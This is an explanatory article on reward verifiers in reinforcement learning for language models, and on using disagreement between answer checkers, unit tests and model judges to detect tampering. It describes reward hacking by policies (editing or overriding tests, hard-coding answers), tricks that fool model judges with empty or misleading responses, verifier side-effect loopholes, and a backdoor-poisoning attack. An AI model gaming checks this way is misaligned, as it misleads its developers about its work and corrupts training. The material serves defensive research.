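# Cross-checking reward verifiers: using disagreement between answer checkers, unit tests and language-model judges to detect tampering

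## What are the three kinds of verifier, and what does it mean for them to disagree?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using an automatic check to decide whether each attempt at a task earns reward. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, because a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe. It kept the framework of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, with a verification function. This function gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. The method spread with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),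 a survey of 58 studies, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

The *policy* is the model in training. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy, including any tools it uses and files it changes. A *verifier* is any program or model that accepts or rejects a rollout. Its verdict determines the reward, so training goes wrong if the verifier is mistaken, if someone has altered it, or if the policy has found a way to fool it. One defence is to run a second verifier of a different kind on the same rollouts and look at the cases where the verdicts differ. The *training verifier* is the one that sets the reward, and the *reference verifier* is the second one, whose verdict doesn't affect the reward.

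### From verdict to reward

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a training step into four stages. The policy produces a group of rollouts for one prompt. The verifier scores each rollout, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training algorithm compares each score with the others in the group, then adjusts the policy to make better-than-average rollouts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

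The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with groups of 64 rollouts per question. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's own average as the yardstick:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the reward of one rollout, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The result, A, is the rollout's *advantage*.

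Suppose a group holds eight rollouts and the verifier accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Now let the verifier also accept a third rollout that is in fact wrong. That rollout moves from −0.58 to +1.29, and the two correct ones drop from +1.73 to +1.29. One mistaken verdict has rewarded a bad attempt and taken credit away from the good ones. (If all eight rollouts receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.)

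When the reward arrives only at the end of a rollout, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. So if a rollout earns a reward after editing a test file, the update reinforces the edit along with everything else the policy wrote.

### What each verifier reads and computes

A *rule-based checker* reads only a small part of a response. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it, and compares it with a reference answer under some notion of equivalence. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, TorchRL, contains a compact example that takes the policy's answer from between two tags and the correct answer from the boxed expression in the published solution. It compares them symbolically if the math-verify package is present; otherwise, it strips the whitespace and compares the strings. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise required the policy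 to put its final mathematical answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that rules could find it.

Rules can also score code without running it. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a model to repair real software by scoring how closely the text of its patch matched the one human developers had merged. The reward was a similarity score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the output was badly formatted. They chose this method because running real projects takes a lot of resources and many projects have no environment to run in.

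An *execution-based verifier* runs the policy's output and checks what it does. For competition programming, it compiles the code and runs it on prepared test cases. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a more elaborate version for bug repair, in which a separate model writes ten tests aimed at the bug and the project's existing tests filter out patches that break something else. A surviving patch's score is the number of new tests it passes.

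Other execution-based verifiers inspect the state that a rollout leaves behind. In *Anchor* (2026), which sets its tasks in business software, the verifier runs named checks on the final records and ignores how the policy produced them. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) query the platform or its database before and after the attempt. The first query guards against tasks that would pass even if the policy did nothing.

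A *language-model judge* reads the rollout as text and gives a verdict. The judge in *R2E-Gym* is a 14-billion-parameter model that receives the task description, the patch and the full record of the policy's thoughts and actions. It predicts YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both words. In mathematics, a judge often gets a reference answer for comparison. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) distinguishes generative judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, from discriminative ones, which output the verdict directly. For coding tasks, *SWE-RM* (2025) makes a broader distinction between execution-based verifiers and "execution-free" ones that rely on a model's score.

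Mixing kinds of verifier helps because they read different things. A policy that overwrites a test file changes the test result, but a judge with access to the file edits can still detect the overwrite. Persuasive commentary may sway a judge but has no effect on a string comparison. However, a rule-based checker and a judge may use the same answer key, and if the key is wrong, they can both be wrong.

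### One coding rollout and one mathematics rollout

Suppose a policy is asked to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The reference solution returns `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The policy's function returns `year % 4 == 0`, which wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year.

A text-similarity checker like the one Wei and colleagues used scores these two expressions at 0.39, so with a pass mark of 0.5 it rejects the rollout. The function passes the unit tests, which try 2023 and 2024, so the execution-based verifier accepts the rollout. A judge that reads the code and applies the century rule rejects it. The checker and the judge both reject the rollout, but only the judge does so because of the bug. The checker would also reject `calendar.isleap(year)`, a correct solution that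 uses Python's standard library, and would score it lower than the faulty one.

In the Countdown game, a mathematical task, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 27, the policy might answer (2 + 7) × 3. If the answer key has 3 × (7 + 2), a checker that compares strings rejects this correct answer. A checker that compares values accepts it, but would also accept 20 + 7, which breaks the rules because 20 is not one of the given numbers. An execution-based verifier needs no key. It evaluates the expression, compares the result with 27, and confirms that each given number appears exactly once. It would accept the policy's answer, as would a competent judge.

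Execution suits Countdown because a program can recompute the answer, but it doesn't suit much of mathematics. If a word problem has the answer 42, there is nothing to run unless someone has written a program that solves the problem independently or substitutes 42 back into its conditions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much work this can take. Its policy must produce a witness, a concrete object that serves as a counterexample in group theory, ring theory or number theory. Each theorem needs its own program to check the witness, and a stronger language model wrote those programs. For a proof in ordinary prose, neither a final-answer comparison nor a test run examines the reasoning, so neither can be used to cross-check the judge's verdict on it.

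Verifiers of different kinds can also perform the same check. When a business task only requires the policy to look something up, the platform's records don't change. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* then parse the policy's final message and compare it with the known answer, as a rule-based checker would. A separate rule-based checker would therefore add very little as a cross-check on these tasks.

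Both verifiers must also return a verdict before their verdicts can be compared. A checker may crash or run out of time, and Xin counts such failures separately from rejections. In *Anchor*, each check can return "not applicable" as well as pass or fail. A monitoring system that records a timeout as a rejection will report disagreements where one verifier never gave a verdict. A verifier that outputs a score needs a pass mark to turn the score into a verdict, and moving the mark changes how often it disagrees with other verifiers.

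### False positives, false negatives and J

A verifier's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts, and its *false negative rate* is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Measured rates vary widely between verifiers and tasks, and language-model judges also have their own biases.

Even a verifier with a low false positive rate can give much of its reward to wrong answers. On a hard task, a policy might produce 900 wrong rollouts and 100 correct ones. A verifier with a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate would accept 45 of the wrong rollouts and 80 of the correct ones, so more than a third of the rewarded rollouts would be wrong.

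Rad and colleagues combine the two rates into one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

For the verifier above, J is 0.75, which is also the gap in average reward between a correct rollout (0.80) and a wrong one (0.05). GRPO subtracts the group average, so a bonus given to every rollout cancels out and the policy learns only from the gap. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong rollouts earn more than correct ones. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, wrong solutions disappear when J is positive and take over when it is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

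J is less useful against tampering, because the analysis assumes that errors occur at fixed rates among correct and wrong rollouts, regardless of their content. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the response that a policy can learn to produce. They cite an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the verifier's one planted flaw was to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. A verifier can therefore have a J close to 1 when its developers measure it, but reward almost only wrong answers once the policy has learned to exploit the flaw.

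### Three causes of a disagreement

The first thing to record about a disagreement is its *direction*, meaning which verifier accepted the rollout and which rejected it. If the training verifier accepted it and the reference verifier rejected it, the policy may have earned reward for cheating. In the opposite case, a false negative in the training verifier is more likely, although an altered answer key can also cause this by making correct answers fail.

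Many disagreements come from error rather than tampering. In examples from Huang and colleagues, a rule-based checker may treat 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as different answers, while a judge can recognise that they are equal. Sometimes the task itself is faulty. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 rebuilt websites for training and testing web agents, used disagreement as a quality filter. Its builders ran candidate test tasks with five models and kept a task only if scripted verifiers and a judging agent agreed on most of the runs.

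The second cause is *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to earn reward without doing the intended task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment that makes this easy to observe. The policy receives the Countdown puzzle as two files, one with the numbers and the target and the other with the test, and it can rewrite both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or make the test always return True. A hidden check, not used in training, tests the answer against the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues define reward hacking as passing the test but failing the hidden check. This definition works in their environment because the original test is exact, so a wrong answer can pass only if the policy has changed one of the files. With ordinary, incomplete unit tests, the definition would also count wrong answers that pass without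 any tampering. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, accept this and call every wrong response that passes a hack.

The third cause is a *poisoned environment*, in which someone has deliberately changed the tests, the answer key, the checker or the prompt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studies an attack of this kind, which uses verifiable rewards to plant a jailbreak backdoor, a hidden trigger that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

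*Tampering* covers both reward hacking and poisoning. The difficulty for cross-checking is that either of them can leave exactly the verdicts that an honest error leaves. The leap-year task shows this with the training verifier running unit tests and a judge as the reference verifier:

| What happened | Code in the rollout | Unit tests | Judge | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test author never thought of century years | `year % 4 == 0` | accept | reject | no |
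| The policy hard-coded the year in the tests | `year == 2024` | accept | reject | no |
| Someone deleted the test for 1900 | `year % 4 == 0` | accept | reject | no |
| The judge misread a library call | `calendar.isleap(year)` | accept | reject | yes |

All four rows have the same verdicts, so telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as the code itself or the history of the test file.

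*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by programming agents, found the same ambiguity when it used tests hidden from the agent as a second check. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones looked like cheating, though some of those failures may only have reflected gaps in the test suite. The check also missed some solutions that used shortcuts and passed the hidden tests, and some agents that tried to cheat but failed the visible ones.

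## How often do answer checkers and unit tests give the wrong verdict?

Disagreement between verifiers is a poor warning of tampering if they often disagree for innocent reasons, so their ordinary error rates matter. Answer checkers and unit tests usually err in opposite directions. In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one, while unit tests tend to accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi found this pattern in their survey, but they add that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Some test suites reject a lot of correct work, and some answer checkers have gaps that let wrong answers through.

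### Correct answers that checkers reject

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and collected two model responses to each problem, 8,000 responses in all. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model.

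They report precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so the false negative rate is one minus recall. Precision on mathematics was about 99% or higher for all three checkers. Recall was lower and varied more:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
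| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the VERL checker on the four math datasets. The other two checkers average 92% to 93%. All three did worst on a separate general science dataset that includes physics and finance, rejecting 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

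Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on responses from the two DeepSeek reasoning models, well below its recall on responses from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers are more difficult for rules to match. They compared different models rather than following one through training, but the result suggests that a checker's false negative rate may rise as a model improves during training.

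High precision doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker accepts 810 of those along with 8 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but it has accepted 8% of the wrong answers. Precision may drop when answers are more complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied problems with answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. The study sampled 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, half in each direction, and asked people to settle them. Two annotators gave the same judgement in 168 cases, and o3 was right in 94% of those. The annotators judged 93 of the 168 answers to be wrong, so Math-Verify had accepted at least 83 wrong answers. Because the sample was balanced by design, it can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are.

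Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined responses that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model answered more than 250,000 mathematical problems four times each, and 226,000 of its responses gave a final answer in the required box but failed the checker. Two language models re-examined each of these responses, and the researchers counted one as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

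The 38.5% is the share of Prime Verifier's rejections that were wrong. Its false negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejected, is much lower. The model wrote about a million responses, so if Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the others, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is close to Huang and colleagues' results. The share of wrong rejections matters more for cross-checking, because a competent judge would overturn nearly two in five of this checker's rejections even without tampering.

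Xu and colleagues also examined rollouts during training on 5,000 hard problems. On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives, and by the end of training about half of the problems had produced at least one. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for 35%. On the problems that account for the difference, the policy had produced a correct solution but learned nothing from it, because every rollout received the same zero reward.

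### Notation, units and extraction

According to Xu and colleagues, the most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in either the reference answer or the response. Formatting came second and notation third. These examples come from three of the studies, including Xin's audit of checker software:

| Reference answer | Policy's answer | What differs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° | radians and degrees | Huang and colleagues |
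| C_n^4 | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | short and expanded forms of one formula | Huang and colleagues |
| −4ni | −4in | order of the symbols, and the typeface of i | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | a full stop | Xin |

In the first example, the problem asks for an angle. A checker that drops the degree sign will compare 45 with π/4, which is about 0.785, and reject the answer. A rule that converts degrees to radians would fix this case, but the checker must first identify the number as an angle, and sometimes only the question makes that clear. In the second example, C_n^4 is the number of ways to choose 4 items from n. With n = 6, both expressions equal 15. A program that reads C_n as a variable and 4 as an exponent cannot determine that the expressions are equal.

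Aggarwal and colleagues give an example in which a symbolic comparison failed because of harmless differences. The reference answer began with "The generating function is" and used n as the index of an infinite product. The policy wrote the same product without the introductory phrase and used m as the index.

Checkers can fail to extract a correct answer before they compare it with the reference. When Xin tested correct answers that followed the phrase "The answer is", three common checkers accepted between 28% and 49% of them. When the answer was in a box, Math-Verify accepted 75% with its default LaTeX setting and 8% when set to read plain expressions, while a string-comparison program from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted none. Xin doesn't count these failures as defects, because some programs expect another component to extract the answer first. But a developer who combines incompatible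 components will still get wrong rewards.

### The same checker with different settings

Xin's audit is the source of the widely varying acceptance rates that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning, for example by adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error by construction, so the audit needed no human or model to label the answers. It covered four checker configurations, each scored on the kinds of rewrite that it claims to handle:

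| Configuration | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string comparison | 95.2% |
| Three-stage check (string, number, symbolic) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% |

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. These are much easier to fix than gaps in its mathematics.

The three-stage check never rejected a rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. It also accepts some wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct value was smaller.

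The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. That figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because about a quarter of the rewrites (8,313 of 31,266) were of kinds that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle. Still, two copies of the same library can disagree often just because they are configured differently.

Real rollouts may produce far less disagreement than deliberate rewrites. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) ran four rule-based checker settings, different from those in the audit, on about 200,000 rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Exact string matching accepted 24.7% of them and the most flexible setting accepted 26.3%, because most of the answers were formatted simply enough for every setting to handle. The settings differed more on some kinds of answer. Among 340 human-labelled answers that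 included a unit, exact matching gave the right verdict 60% of the time, while a checker that parsed the number was right on every one it judged.

### Wrong programs that unit tests accept

A wrong program passes its unit tests if it fails only on inputs that the tests don't try. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training, using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

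The experiment's two arms differed only in the tests a rollout had to pass to earn reward. The leaky arm used the original MBPP tests, and the hardened arm replaced them with the extra MBPP+ tests. Both arms trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps of GRPO, with five random seeds. Zhang counted a rollout as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

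Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check identified 77 of the 250 tasks as leaky. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rollouts rewarded in the leaky arm were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

The leaky arm's training reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's, but on held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, the hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The leak therefore inflated the reward but did little measurable damage to ability. Two other small models gave similar results on the main measures, but larger models or longer training might not.

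The extra tests also give wrong verdicts, so Zhang audited all 2,821 recorded false positives under written rules. Only 47.57% contained code that was definitely wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. In the others, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, required a convention that the task left open, or run into a time or memory limit. The share of wrong code was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests.

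If the original tests were the training verifier and the extra tests were the reference verifier, a monitor would report exactly these 2,821 rollouts as disagreements. About half exposed a real error in the training verifier, but a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. The false positives did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. A monitor that treated every disagreement as tampering would have raised 2,821 false alarms.

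### Why these errors don't average out

Researchers studying noisy rewards often flip verdicts at random, independently for each attempt. Zhang cites a study in which up to 15% noise of this kind did little harm to training. Errors caused by gaps in a test suite are different because the suite is deterministic, so the same program gets the same wrong verdict every time.

The faulty leap-year function, `year % 4 == 0`, shows the difference. Suppose the policy writes it 200 times during training. A verifier that accepts wrong programs at random 5% of the time would reward it about 10 times. A correct function would earn far more on average, and the gap would become clearer with more rollouts. The unit tests reward the faulty function all 200 times, as they would a correct one. The tests' J is zero for these two programs, so more rollouts can't separate them.

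GRPO's group comparison doesn't correct false positives either. If a group contains five correct functions and three copies of the faulty one, all eight pass and every advantage is zero. If the other five programs fail instead, the three faulty functions receive all the positive advantage. Zhang found that in 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted rollout, every accepted rollout was a false positive.

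Rule-based checkers repeat their errors in the same way. If a checker can't read a particular notation, it will reject that notation every time, and the rollouts in a group answer the same question, often in the same format. In the study of real rollouts, Xin estimated the correlation between checker errors within a group of eight at 0.53. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective group size:

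8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

By this measure, eight verdicts carry about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent verdicts would. Xin warns that the correlation may partly reflect prompt difficulty, since a hard prompt can produce errors across a whole group even if the errors are otherwise unrelated. Either way, a monitor will be overconfident if it counts eight disagreements on one prompt as eight independent pieces of evidence.

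### Correct programs that tests reject

Unit tests can also be too strict, especially when they come from real software projects. SWE-bench and its successors give an agent a bug report from an open-source project and grade the agent's repair with tests from the project's fix. The project's developers wrote most of those tests to check their fix, so the tests may require details that aren't in the bug report.

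OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. In one task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

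OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. At least about 16% of the full set of 500 tasks are faulty, and the share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many benchmark tasks have tests that reject reasonable repairs. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable repair would pass, and flagged the task if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be overly strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, the goal is to stop a date-selection widget from crashing when it receives a huge number, but the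 test requires the widget to return the exact string "0-0-0", which nothing in the bug report suggests.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 repairs that had failed, and 61% now passed. Some may have passed only because the new tests were too weak. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs also passed.

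The same kind of fault affects training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes a task in which the help text omits one of the program's options. One repair added the option to the printed text, which fixed the problem the user had reported. It earned zero reward because the test also expected the function to return the text as a string, as the original developers' fix did.

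The same benchmark can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It listed overly strict tests and tests that cover too little among the main causes.

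Adding more tests reduces false positives but can create false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes both outcomes with automatically generated tests. On one task, the new tests lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions by 7.33 percentage points, and manual inspection showed that the rejected solutions had real bugs. On another, the generated inputs were so slow to process that most correct solutions timed out. On two more, the tests used inputs outside the task's specification. Tests written by language models need particular care. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which 61.9% of model-written repairs to test suites were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

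### Agents that do the task and something else

Verifiers that inspect the state of a website or database can reject correct work too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. The verifier had rejected valid work in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%.

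Their false positives are harder to see, because an agent can complete the task and also change something it should have left alone. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) distinguishes the *postcondition*, which is the change the user asked for, from the *frame condition*, which is that everything else stays as it was. Abrich edited reference solutions known to be correct so that they broke one condition or the other, then ran them through the original verifiers. A separate check of the final state confirmed what each edit had done.

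AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payment services. In one task, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich's edited version sent one of them twice, and the verifier accepted it because it matches each new request to a person and an amount but doesn't count the requests. Abrich tried repeating the last action in 16 families of tasks. The repeat changed the stored data in five families, and the verifiers missed the change in two of those, covering six tasks. Adding one line that counts the new records made the verifiers reject all six duplicates while still accepting the correct solutions.

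WorkArena sets office tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform. Its form verifier is designed to detect unrequested changes using a script in the web page, which sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. However, submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag usually disappears before the verifier reads it. When Abrich ran the verifier once, after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. Running the verifier after every step caught many of these changes, but it still gave full reward in all eight runs where the agent filled in an extra text or reference field just before submitting.

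The same verifiers enforced the postcondition well, rejecting 252 of the 261 runs in which Abrich planted missing work or wrong values. The other nine were harmless because the field the agent skipped already held the right value.

Abrich chose the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents exploit them. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, agents made the same call twice in 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request, although all 29 failed. Abrich also points to three published training methods that use a set of tasks including the dinner payment. Their rewards depend only on the test verdicts, so a duplicate request would earn the full reward. Nobody has yet trained a policy to see whether it learns to exploit this.

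A second verifier that checks only for the requested change will miss side effects. A language-model judge can read the whole record of an agent's actions, but Abrich cites a benchmark on which the judge that was best at spotting this kind of mistake correctly identified it in only 24.1% of 232 runs. Comparing the entire database before and after the attempt would be more reliable, but the comparison must allow for timestamps and other fields that change legitimately, and for tasks with more than one acceptable result, or it will reject correct work.

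## How do the biases of language-model judges distort the comparison?

A language-model judge can recognise that 45° equals π/4, and it can reject a program for a bug that the tests miss, so it is useful to compare its verdicts with those of a rule-based checker or a test suite. But the judge's own mistakes can distort the comparison. If it contradicts a verifier that was right, it creates a false alarm. If it accepts a cheating rollout that the training verifier also accepted, their verdicts match and the comparison doesn't reveal the cheating.

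### The lean towards acceptance

Gupta and Joshi found that model-based verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong answers. One of their examples comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested a judge and a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives it a J of about 0.50. The checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.90.

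Suppose a policy produces 500 correct and 500 wrong rollouts, and the two verifiers' errors are unrelated. The judge would accept about 212 rollouts that the checker rejects. About four in five of these (168) would be wrong answers, and the other 44 would be correct answers that the checker had failed to recognise. The judge would also reject about 73 correct answers that the checker accepts. The verifiers would therefore disagree on more than a quarter of the rollouts without any tampering.

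Other judges do much better in that position. Huang and colleagues gave several judges only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was right 79% of the time when it overruled the checker, and it recovered 59% of the correct answers. These averages imply a false positive rate of roughly 3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for verification was right 90% of the time when it overruled the checker, and it recovered 86% of the correct answers. A developer therefore has to measure how a particular judge performs before deciding whether to trust it over the checker.

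Some judges make the opposite error and reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to screen tasks for a dataset of scientific programming problems. The judge examined the files that each reference solution produced and decided whether they were complete and meaningful. One of the researchers labelled 52 of these outputs by hand, and the judge agreed on 48. It rejected the other four, which the researcher had accepted.

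The precision and recall that Moussa and colleagues report imply that the human rejected 21 outputs and the judge accepted none of them. With so few cases, the judge's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 13%. The outputs also came from reference solutions, not from a policy that earns reward by passing. A strict judge suited this task because a wrong rejection only meant discarding a usable problem. But in cross-checking, wrongly rejecting an honest rollout can make it look like a successful cheat.

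### Accepting responses with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on ten responses that made no attempt to answer the question, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The judges saw the question and the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the response didn't match. These are the acceptance rates on one of the study's five benchmarks, a set of general reasoning questions:

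| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most effective response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Gupta and Joshi report higher averages across the whole study, including 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more robust. However, larger models weren't always more robust than smaller ones, as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty responses more than five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version.

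Prompting a judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several of its verdicts, didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably, but the question is sometimes needed to interpret an answer, for example when a number is an angle. Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses, cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the ten responses, and its agreement with human labels on ordinary answers remained high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90).

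A deterministic verifier is a good safeguard against this fault. An empty response contains no final answer to extract and no program to run, so a rule-based checker or a test suite won't accept it. If the judge sets the reward, a sudden series of rollouts that the judge accepts but the checker can't parse is strong evidence that the policy has found a weakness in the judge, as happened in the training run that led Zhao and colleagues to the problem. The monitor must keep the rollouts in which the checker finds no answer, or it will discard this evidence. The fault matters less when the checker sets the reward and the judge is the reference verifier, because fooling the judge then doesn't increase the reward.

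Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of manipulations. They designed 13 patterns, including empty symbols, gibberish and misleading prefixes, and applied each to 471 mathematical problems. The judges again saw the reference answer. The highest success rate was 77.9%, for a pattern called "answer explanation" against a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. General-purpose models were often harder to fool. The same pattern worked 7.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 16.6% on Qwen2.5-32B and never on Qwen2.5-72B, so robustness didn't rise steadily with size.

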